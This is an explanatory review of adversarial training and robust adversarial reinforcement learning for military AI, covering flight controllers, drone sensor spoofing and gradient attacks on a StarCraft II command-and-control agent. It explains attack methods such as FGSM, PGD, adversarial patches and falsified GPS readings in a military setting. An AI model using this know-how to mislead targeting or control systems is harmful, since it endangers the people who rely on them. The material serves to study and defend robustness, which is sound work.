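# Adversarial Training and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Military AI, and the Use of Exercise Data

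## What robustness means for a military model, and where its training data come from

Armed forces are adopting machine-learning models that steer aircraft, recognise targets in imagery and propose plans to commanders. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters, either by fitting examples or by rewarding good results in a simulator. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in training, whether by chance or because an enemy deliberately changed them. Adversarial training tries to improve robustness by training the model on inputs or conditions chosen to make it fail. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error, and developers can include opponents and disturbances in the trials. The results of both methods depend on the training data.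 Much of this data comes from simulation, and records from exercises, flight tests and combat can help to correct the simulation.

A model can become unreliable when it is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study that advises the US Department of the Air Force on testing, gives several examples. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in that weather. Incoming data also drift away from the training set when dirt builds up on a sensor, the landscape in satellite images changes, or a technician updates the sensor's software. Much of this drift is gradual. Models also cannot reliably detect inputs outside the range of their training, so they keep producing answers as before.

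An enemy also deliberately alters what reaches the sensor, using camouflage, concealment and deception, without breaking into the computer. An enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it. In a risk analysis, the European Defence Agency describes this vulnerability as potentially "highly precarious" in military applications, where reliability matters most.

Robustness can mean withstanding natural changes, such as weather, wear, new terrain and new equipment, or withstanding adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. An attacker searches for the model's weak points, while natural changes such as fog do not target them. A test against weather therefore measures typical performance over a range of conditions, while a test against an attacker measures the worst case within some limit on the alterations.

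### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and D is the distribution that such pairs come from. The parameters are θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for each input. The outer part chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. In practice, a computer alternates between the two steps, attacking a batch of training inputs and then adjusting the parameters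 to do better on the altered batch.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results and reports "vehicle" when the score is positive. The input is (1, 0.5), and a vehicle is present. With weights (2, −1), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the model is correct. Now suppose an attacker can shift each input value up or down by as much as 0.6. The most damaging attack lowers the value with the positive weight and raises the other, which gives (0.4, 1.1) and a score of 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the model no longer reports "vehicle". With weights (1, 0), the score without an attack is only 1.0, but the same attacker can lower it only to 0.4, so the model still reports "vehicle".

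| Weights | Clean score | Worst score | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The table uses a common loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)). Ordinary training selects (2, −1) because it has the lower clean loss, while adversarial training selects (1, 0) because it has the lower worst-case loss, even though its margin on clean input is smaller.

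The arithmetic holds for any linear model. When the limit applies to each input value separately, the worst shift follows the signs of the weights, as Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) set out in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. The damage equals the attacker's budget times the size of the weights, a relation that Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) derive for several kinds of limit in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. For a limit on each input value, size means the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a model with weights (2, −1) loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and one with weights (1, 0) loses 0.6.

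There is no such shortcut for deep neural networks, so an attack has to be found by searching. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that networks trained against FGSM were insufficiently protected against PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. Against attackers without direct access to the network, the figures were above 95% and 64%. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images.

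A low worst-case loss protects only against changes inside S. If S contains only faint shifts in pixel values, the training does not guarantee protection against a tarpaulin, a decoy or an adversarial patch (a printed pattern that an attacker places in the scene). This is the main reason for caution about applying laboratory results in the field. The National Academies committee found that defences aimed at known attacks do not work against novel ones, and that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. It also noted that much of the research gives the attacker unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security should usually prevent in a deployed Air Force system. Such security gives only partial protection, because an attack developed on an accessible model can also work against a hidden one.

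### Why one kind of robustness does not bring the other

Suppose the shifts of up to 0.6 are random and independent for the two inputs, with every value in the range equally likely. The weights (2, −1) then give the wrong answer about once in 64 draws. Testers could run a long series of trials in mixed weather without noticing this flaw, even though an attacker can trigger it every time.

Adversarial training can also make a model fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. If a software update lowers both sensor readings by 1.1, the input becomes (−0.1, −0.6). The weights (2, −1) still give a positive score, 0.4, because the two errors partly cancel. The weights chosen by adversarial training give −0.1, so the model misses the vehicle. The shift is larger than the one the training allowed for, so the training did not guarantee any protection against it.

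*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and likewise found little or no transfer from robustness against artificial changes, including adversarial ones, to robustness against changes that arise in real photographs. The one partial exception was in one of two test sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, where adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 percentage points higher than their clean accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that, among models of one common design, accuracy on those frames was still 8.5 points lower on average than without it. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several kinds of natural change, and it did not do so reliably, since one model trained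 on 300 million images showed no benefit.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models. It found that, for a given network design, adversarial training made models more robust to attack but lowered their performance on most of the natural-shift datasets.

Moayeri and colleagues propose that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which accompany the answer in the training data but do not determine it. In a military collection, the spurious feature might be the desert behind a vehicle, while the core feature that determines the answer is the vehicle's outline. An attacker can change an image only by a limited amount. If the model uses only the outline, the attacker can concentrate the whole change there, but a model that also uses the desert forces the attacker to spread it. Adversarial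 training therefore encourages the model to use the background, and performance suffers when the unit deploys to a forest. Across twenty adversarially trained image models and five datasets, the researchers found heavier reliance on backgrounds than in ordinary models.

Researchers dispute how general this is. When the limit applies to each input value separately, Moayeri and colleagues' theory predicts the harm only if the spurious feature has the larger scale. Wang and colleagues show that, with this kind of limit and moderately biased data, adversarial changes can even reduce reliance on spurious features. Their experiments use synthetic data, so the result is better treated as a reason not to assume that the trade-off always holds. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that resistance to attack carried over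 to image domains absent from training. That is encouraging for anyone who must deploy a model in a new theatre, but it doesn't establish whether the defence makes the move easier.

CLIP, a model that links images with text, had a reputation for coping well with natural changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that it is not robust to attacks or synthetic changes, and that overlap between its training data and the test sets may partly explain its earlier good results.

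Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, and the effects may differ in size for infrared, radar or flight control. The evidence is still enough to reject the argument, which a supplier might make, that a model hardened against attack must also be ready for bad weather.

### Reinforcement learning and the simulator

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer to one input, a model that flies an aircraft makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes what comes next. Reinforcement learning (RL) is designed for such problems. At each step, the agent (the model that acts) receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training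 adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

In air combat, the state might include the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude and the relative position of an opponent. The actions are stick and throttle settings. The designer might give a positive reward for a position behind the opponent and a large penalty for descending below a safe altitude. The designer does not specify which manoeuvres to fly, so the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour the designer did not intend. The min-max idea also applies here, with total reward in place of loss. The designer looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the worst permitted disturbance. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second agent learns to produce those disturbances.

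Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and early policies crash, so developers train in simulation to avoid the expense and risk of training in the real world. This creates a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a model's performance in simulation and in reality. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) traces the gap to discrepancies in sensor data and in dynamics, the physical rules by which actions have effects. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds actuation, the step from a command to an actual movement. For an aircraft, these discrepancies might be a camera that blurs in turbulence, drag that differs from the simulator's figure, and a control surface that responds a fraction of a second late. Small errors accumulate because a slightly wrong action leads to a state that was rare or absent in training. Military simulators have another source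 of error, the simulated enemy, whose behavior comes from a programmer or another learning agent.

Domain randomisation is the usual first remedy. The developer varies the simulator's settings at random during training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the model has met. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation (lighting, textures, backgrounds) from dynamics randomisation (masses, friction, contact forces). *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. The most advanced versions use real-world data to guide the simulator's settings, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026). This is one possible use for exercise or flight records. *Zero-shot Transfer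 of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known mathematical bounds on the gap under domain randomisation all assume, at the least, a finite set of actions. They therefore do not cover a control stick, which moves continuously. Random variation is also a poor substitute for an opponent. In the two-weight example, it would expose the weakness only once in 64 tries.

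### Simulation, exercises, flight tests and combat

Real data for training military models are hard to get, and simulation is imperfect. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data?*, which introduces a report from NATO's cyber-defence centre, real military data tend to be highly classified and may be too few to train a model, while simulated data may not represent the real world accurately. The four main sources of training data have quite different strengths.

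| Source | Realism | Volume | Labels | Rare events | Real opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only what its builders modelled | As much as computing allows | Exact and nearly free | On demand, if someone thought of them | No |
| Exercises | Real people, equipment and terrain; simulated weapon effects | Modest, in bursts | Partial, from instruments and observers | Few; safety rules exclude the most dangerous | Friendly troops who play the enemy |
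| Flight tests | Real aircraft in controlled conditions | Small; every hour needs an aircraft, a crew and airspace | Precise, from instruments | Some, approached in careful steps | Sometimes a friendly aircraft |
| Combat | Complete | Uneven; large for some sensors | Often missing or unconfirmed | Present, but nobody can repeat them | Yes |

Labels are the correct answers attached to records. A simulator holds the true position of every vehicle. In combat, a drone may record thousands of hours of video without anyone confirming whether the shape under the trees was a tank or a decoy. Exercise data, meaning records from sensors and human observers, fall between the two. They can show what a unit did and sometimes why, but the opposing force follows safety rules and its own side's idea of enemy doctrine. A model may learn that idea rather than how the enemy actually fights.

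Developers can train a model directly on records, through imitation learning (copying recorded decisions) or offline RL (RL from a fixed set of records, without new trials). They can also use records to correct the simulator and then train the model there, which yields much more training from a few flight hours. Or they can hold records back for testing. Testing competes with the other uses, because a record that helped tune the simulator can no longer provide an independent test of it.

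The National Academies committee calls the collection and use of operational data, which come from real equipment and people, key to mitigating threats to an AI component. It also warns that an enemy who influences those data can push the retrained model in a direction that suits the enemy. Data from friendly exercises are much less exposed to this risk than combat data because no real enemy takes part, which also makes them less realistic.

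### Measures of robustness and efficiency

Evaluation starts with performance on clean input, measured by accuracy for a classifier and by win rate or total reward for an agent. What counts as good performance depends on the mission. A system that selects targets for weapons may need high precision, so that few of its detections are false, while a surveillance system may accept false alarms in return for high recall, so that it misses little.

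Performance under attack is the same quantity measured while an attacker interferes. The figure means little without the type of attack, its permitted size and what the attacker knew. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, warn that errors in evaluation often lead to overestimates of robustness. They test models with a standard set of attacks and invite outsiders to design new ones against individual defences. Testing at one attack size is seldom enough. The weights (2, −1) withstand shifts below 0.5 and the weights (1, 0) withstand shifts below 1.0, so both would pass a test at 0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against attack strength, and they trace contradictory published claims about two families of networks to differences in the strengths tested. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees* (2023) makes the same case for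 natural shifts, where a model's lead over others can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger.

The size of a drop in accuracy can also mislead. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first model's drop is much smaller, but the second is still slightly more accurate under the shift. A useful defence should raise accuracy under the shift, and by more than any gain in clean accuracy would explain.

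The gap between simulated and real results is a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real world, on the same task and by the same measure. Studies should report both scores along with the gap, because a poor policy can have a small gap, as can a good policy whose real-world test was easy and closely copied the simulation.

Efficiency can be measured in training steps, computing, data or retraining time. Training steps are the decisions an agent takes while it learns, or the updates to a model's parameters. Computing is the processor time or number of operations those steps require. Data is the number of labelled images, exercise records or flight hours. Retraining time runs from the arrival of new data to a model that is ready for use, and it may matter more than the other measures against an enemy who adapts. Reducing one of these often increases another. Simulation reduces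 flight hours but requires more computing, and a ten-step attack inside adversarial training adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update. A claim that a method is "more efficient" is therefore incomplete without the measure used and the level of performance the method reached.

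## Training flight controllers against a learned adversary

Random variation in a simulator can miss the disturbance that would bring an aircraft down, so robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second agent to look for it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the method, based on the idea from control engineering that an error in the model of a machine has much the same effect as an extra force on the machine. If a simulator has too little friction, for example, the real machine behaves like the simulated one with an extra force opposing its motion. A policy that withstands every force up to a certain strength should therefore withstand many simulator errors, including ones nobody anticipated.

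### How the two agents train

The protagonist is the agent that flies, and the adversary is the agent that disturbs it. At each step both observe the state and act. The protagonist moves the controls while the adversary applies, say, a gust, and the simulator works out the next state and a reward r. The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r. Their rewards always sum to zero, so the adversary gains only when the protagonist does worse. If μ is the protagonist's policy and ν the adversary's, the goal is

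$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right]$$

where s is the state, a is the protagonist's action, d is the disturbance and T is the number of steps in a run. The disturbance comes from a policy that plans over a whole flight, which lets the adversary prepare a failure several steps ahead.

Training goes as follows:

1. Give both policies random parameters.
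2. Hold the adversary fixed, fly the protagonist against it in the simulator, and update the protagonist to raise its total reward.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed, run more flights, and update the adversary to lower that reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the protagonist.

The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist can overfit to a fixed opponent. The designer chooses what the adversary can act on and how strongly. The adversary can even do things no real opponent could, such as change the friction mid-run. If its strength is set to zero, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is ordinary RL. Very large forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task.

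Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated machines, from a pole balanced on a cart to a two-legged walker, and trained 50 policies for each task. Policies trained with an adversary kept more of their reward when mass or friction differed between training and testing. Pinto and colleagues also claim that the method improves performance without any disturbance. The average over the 50 policies supports this on the four harder tasks, but the best policies trained with the method were clearly better on only two of the five machines, equal on the pole and slightly worse on the other two.

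The adversaries learned, for example, to push an upright pole in the cart's direction of travel when the cart was already moving fast. This forced the cart to speed up further and risk running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

### What robustness costs

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of a worst-case policy. Policy A flies fast and close to its limits, while policy B keeps more in reserve.

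| Policy | Return in calm air | Return in gusts | Average if gusts come one time in ten | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

Ordinary RL in a simulator with this weather selects A. RARL selects B, because its adversary can always produce a gust, which reduces A's score to 2. B scores an average of 2.3 points less per flight than A, and 3 points less on every calm day.

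Whether B's lower score in calm air is worth accepting depends partly on how often gusts occur. If p is their frequency, A averages 10 − 8p and B averages 7 − p, so B is better on average once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Natural gusts may rarely be that frequent, but an enemy who can cause the disturbance at will can push p towards 1, where B leads by 4 points.

The choice also depends on what a low return means. If a return below 3 means that the aircraft is lost, A loses one aircraft in every ten flights on average, and a given aircraft has about a 35% chance of surviving ten flights. That may be acceptable for a cheap drone on a one-way mission, but it isn't for a crewed jet.

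A designer can aim between the average and the worst case by maximising the average over some worst share of flights, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over the worst tenth of flights, A averages 2 and B averages 6. Over the worst fifth, half of which are calm, A averages 6 and B 6.5. Over the worst quarter, A is ahead, with 6.8 against 6.6. Pinto and colleagues start from this measure but use the adversary's strength in place of the share, because a stronger adversary concentrates training on a smaller and worse set of flights. Whoever sets that strength therefore decides how much ordinary performance to give up, and that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the mission as much as to the programmer.

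### A small aeroplane with uncertain aerodynamics

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) applies RARL to a model of a 4.9 kg uncrewed aeroplane with a 2.12 m wingspan. The simulated aircraft moves and rotates in all three dimensions, and its physical and aerodynamic values come from experiments. The controller must follow figure-of-eight paths at about 21 m/s by adjusting the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle 25 times a second. The simulator adds sensor noise, control delays, gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s.

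The adversary alters not the wind but the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft, which simulates errors in the engineers' measurements. Marquis and colleagues took the limits on the size and speed of these changes from flight data, a small but useful example of using operational data in adversarial training.

For comparison, the researchers trained other controllers with random changes within the same limits. They trained four controllers of each kind for 100 rounds and four for 500, then flew each 1,000 times in simulation. The adversary in these tests had learned to disturb a different, conventional controller, so none of the learned controllers had been trained against it.

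| Training | Mean path error | Maximum path error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversarial, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversarial, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

Adversarial training gave the worst tracking after 100 rounds, when it had probably not converged, and the best after 500. After 500 rounds, its average maximum error was 24% below that of the better random group, and all four controllers had a smaller maximum error than any of the eight trained on random changes. The improvement in mean error was smaller, about 12%, and the two groups' mean errors overlapped slightly.

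On the short schedule, random changes were clearly better, which complicates the claim that an adversary makes training more efficient by supplying hard cases directly. RARL also uses more simulation for the same number of rounds, because it collects a separate batch of 16,384 steps for each of its two agents. Over 500 rounds, that is about 91 hours of simulated flight for each agent. More flying would probably not have helped the controllers trained with random changes, though, because their tracking got slightly worse between 100 and 500 rounds.

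Marquis and colleagues then trained a new controller for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a conventional one derived mathematically from the aircraft model. The learned controller's mean error was 2.29 m under random changes and 2.77 m under adversarial ones, compared with 4.98 m and 5.96 m for the conventional controller. The learned controller was about twice as accurate, but the adversary increased both controllers' errors by roughly a fifth, so the advantage looks more like better flying in general than special resistance to attack. The comparison did not include a controller trained on random changes for 1,000 rounds, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

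Nothing was flown. The researchers name flight tests as future work and warn that other choices of reward or disturbance could give different results.

### Why alternating updates can go in circles

RARL aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Alternating updates may never reach one, as another set of invented returns shows. A drone must fly east while the adversary sends wind from the north or the south. This scenario is adapted from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* by Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020).

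| Protagonist's choice | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 9 | 1 |
| Lean south | 1 | 9 |
| Stay level and fly slowly | 6 | 6 |

If the adversary starts with a north wind, the protagonist learns to lean north and earns a return of 9. The adversary then switches to a south wind, which cuts the return to 1. The protagonist learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. Slow level flight has the highest worst-case return, but the protagonist never selects it because leaning the right way earns more against either wind alone. If each flight instead uses one of two adversaries chosen at random, one for each wind, leaning averages 5 and level flight earns 6, so the protagonist learns the safer policy.

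Real training takes small steps instead of jumping from one best reply to the next, but the difficulty remains. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar found that RARL's greedy alternation could easily destabilise even systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a basic setting in control theory.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated robots against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each run. Training against a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness, and new adversaries could exploit the resulting policies. Populations improved robustness on every task they tried, but did only about as well as domain randomisation, which has no adversary to train. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had trained the randomised agents directly on the ranges of mass and friction used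 for validation.

A similar result comes from competitive games. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, report that earlier defences protected an agent against one particular opponent but left it vulnerable to new ones. In their two simple environments, attackers needed more training to beat an agent that had trained against a larger population of opponents. A high score against the training adversary is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since that adversary may have been poor. A stricter test is to freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it.

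Wind farms provide a civil comparison of training schedules. A turbine leaves a wake of slow air behind it, and a central controller can turn the front turbine slightly aside so that the wake misses the next one. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained such controllers for two simulated turbines while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. They tried three schedules:

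- **Arms race:** each new controller trains only against the latest adversary.
- **Synthetic self-play:** each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise, drawn at random.
- **Self-play:** the controller and the adversary learn at the same time.

Even in its worst test, the best arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained only on random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst test. Arms-race controllers sometimes forgot how to operate with accurate sensors and relearned it several rounds later. The researchers chose the best controller from each schedule after testing them all on the same five wind cases, which biases the winner's results upward. They expect different random starts to give different results and think it likely that none of the schedules would ever converge. Self-play also ran in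 one copy of the simulator while the other two schedules ran in six, so differences in the results may not be due to the schedule alone. A developer who uses an arms race should at least save every controller, since the last one may be worse than an earlier one.

In the same study, a conventional controller could not produce less power than turbines that face the wind, because Quick and colleagues did not let the false readings change the reference direction from which its turbines turned. The attack removed most of the controller's gains, but this fixed engineering limit prevented a loss anywhere near 39%.

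### Adversaries that are too strong

Worst-case training can also produce a controller that is too cautious. Suppose the adversary in the earlier example can create a storm more violent than any the aircraft will meet. Policy A earns 0 in that storm and policy B earns 1. A third policy, C, barely leaves the launch point and earns 3 in any weather. RARL selects C, although B would earn at least 6 in any weather that really occurs. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, a 2022 paper on this problem, notes that earlier methods assume the designer has set the range of disturbances correctly. The flight-data limits in the study by Marquis and colleagues are one way to make that assumption more reasonable.

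A strong adversary can also prevent the protagonist from learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* observes that, for machines that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. A controller learns little from another push when its aircraft is already tumbling. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a simulated walker that spent much of its training close to the ground and almost motionless. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to −(r + R), where R grows as the walker nears a fall, so the adversary gains less from attacking a walker that is already close to falling.

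RACER had the highest average return on all four of its test tasks, but its lead on the hopping task means little because its return there was 190 with a standard deviation of 191 over five training runs. Plain RARL had a higher average return on every task than a method that raises the adversary's strength on a hand-made schedule. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies similar gradual strengthening to drones by slowly widening the permitted changes to what the policy observes. Gradual strengthening is a sensible remedy, but Wu and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it works everywhere.

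In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained controllers for a four-rotor drone in five kinds of simulated wind, from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere. Simple gusts with random settings gave the best controller in every test, and the ranking was the same for a 27 g drone. The limit was control authority, meaning how much force and torque the rotors could still produce, so some disturbances are beyond any policy. Huang did not test a learned adversary, but the result suggests trying simple random gusts before anything more elaborate.

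### ARMOR: teaching a drone to withstand false sensor readings

An attacker can falsify what an aircraft senses instead of disturbing the aircraft itself, for instance by sending it false GPS signals. The controller then responds correctly to the wrong position. (The StarCraft II case includes attacks of this kind on an agent that commands units.) *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone controller that learns to withstand such attacks without using a trained adversary. Canada's Department of National Defence paid for part of the work.

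The training has two stages. In the first, a simulator injects attacks from a prepared set. A network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's state, along with information from the simulator that a real drone would not have: which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The encoder compresses all of this into a short numerical summary, and a policy learns to fly by RL with this summary as its only input.

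In the second stage, a student encoder learns to produce the same summary from only the last 200 steps of sensor-derived data. Supervised learning trains it to match the teacher's summaries and the resulting control actions. The policy stays the same, and of the two encoders, only the student goes on the drone. History helps because a false position can look plausible at any one moment but not match the speed and heading of the previous seconds.

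Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with their own RARL controller, which they trained against false sensor readings. They counted a flight as a success if the drone finished within 5 m of its goal.

| Test | RARL success | RARL crashes | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on five sensors, one at a time (average) | 83% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| GPS error that grows slowly | 63.2% | 18.4% | 80.7% | 0% |
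| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

The claim of similar effectiveness holds for the ordinary attacks, where ARMOR leads by about four points and neither controller crashed. (The article's text gives ARMOR's average as 88%, slightly higher than the individual figures support.) The claim about unseen attacks on a single sensor also holds, by a wide margin. RARL's collapse in these tests is to be expected, because training against false GPS positions does not teach a policy to discount false gyroscope readings.

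When two sensors failed together, ARMOR's success rate fell by a further 10 to 15 points, a limitation Dash and colleagues acknowledge. ARMOR still did far better than RARL, but a drone that completes only about half its missions under attack is hardly secure, and an enemy able to attack one sensor may well attack two.

RARL took nearly 1.2 million simulated steps to reach a reward of about 2,100, and ARMOR reached a similar level in about 600,000, so "far fewer" steps means about half as many. The step counts also leave out the computation needed to train two encoders, and the teacher requires a simulator that labels every attack exactly.

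ARMOR removes the adversary, but it also adds a memory of 200 steps, which the original form of RARL lacks. The memory might help a RARL policy too, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the adversary. They also cover only one model of quadcopter in one simulator, with no real flights.

Other projects have flown teacher-trained policies on real drones. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single policy for many kinds of quadrotor, which learned by imitating teacher policies. Its developers flew it outdoors in wind of about 7 m/s with gusts up to 10 m/s, and it recovered when they struck the drones with a tool. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained with true disturbance values from the simulator. A learned estimate then replaced those values, and the policy flew small drones with loads swinging beneath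 them. Neither project tested its method directly against RARL, so these flights don't show whether a teacher is better than an adversary. The second project's results are encouraging for anyone with few flight records. The difference between predicted and real disturbances was close to a simple scaling plus a constant offset, so correcting the simulation did not require extensive retraining on real flights.

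## A command-and-control agent under attack in StarCraft II

False readings can also mislead a model that commands a whole force. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, trained an agent to direct troops in the video game StarCraft II and then altered what it observed. The researchers came from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, which partly funded the work. Their long-term interest was an assistant that recommends plans to a commander. The agent was a research prototype trained only in the game.

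### The battle and the agent

Earlier Army work had adapted the game by replacing its icons with military symbols, building new maps and scaling the speed, range and damage of its units to resemble real equipment. Dabholkar and colleagues used two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts developed, the agent's Blue force attacks across a dry riverbed that can be crossed at only two points. In NTC, a map of the area around the National Training Center in California, Blue defends Fort Irwin. A fixed script controlled the Red force in both.

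At each step the agent received a 256 × 256 image of the map, showing terrain and unit positions, and a list of 287 numbers that included each unit's type, health and position. It gave orders to five groups in turn: aviation, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and tanks. Each group could do nothing or attack towards the centre of one of nine map sectors. The agent earned 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. In TigerClaw it also earned 10 points for each unit that crossed the riverbed and lost 10 for each that retreated.

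The researchers trained agents with two RL algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can change the policy. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the agent in parallel and combines what they learn. PPO training took about 134,000 battles and A3C training about 376,000.

### What the false readings did

The attacker in the study had a full copy of the agent's policy network and could change the image and the numbers before they reached the agent. Nobody knows the best order at every moment of a battle, so the researchers treated the agent's own most likely order as the correct one. They used FGSM, the one-step attack, to shift the inputs by an amount ε in the direction that made this order less likely. They chose FGSM because it needs less computation than stronger attacks such as PGD, which might do more damage with the same ε.

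They ran 100 battles at each noise level and present the rewards as plots, without exact figures.

| Noise level (ε) | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.08 | A steep fall in the median in most cases, but results vary widely between battles |
| 0.1 | The best compromise between damage and concealment, in the researchers' judgement |
| Above 0.1 | Little further damage for each increase; results vary less, but a person could spot the changes more easily |

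Blue's aviation was essential to winning TigerClaw. Under attack, the PPO agent's aviation finished with 2% of its health on average, while Red's finished with 77%, more than without the attack. The false readings sent Blue groups to sectors with no enemy or made them move back and forth around one position. In NTC, the agent normally pursued Red aggressively, but under attack it retreated to the bottom of the map. Blue's casualties in NTC rose only slightly because its units avoided the fight, so a casualty count alone would have understated the attack's effect.

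Changes to the image caused most of the drop in mean reward. For ε below 0.5, altering the image alone lowered the reward about as much as altering both inputs, while altering the numbers alone had little effect.

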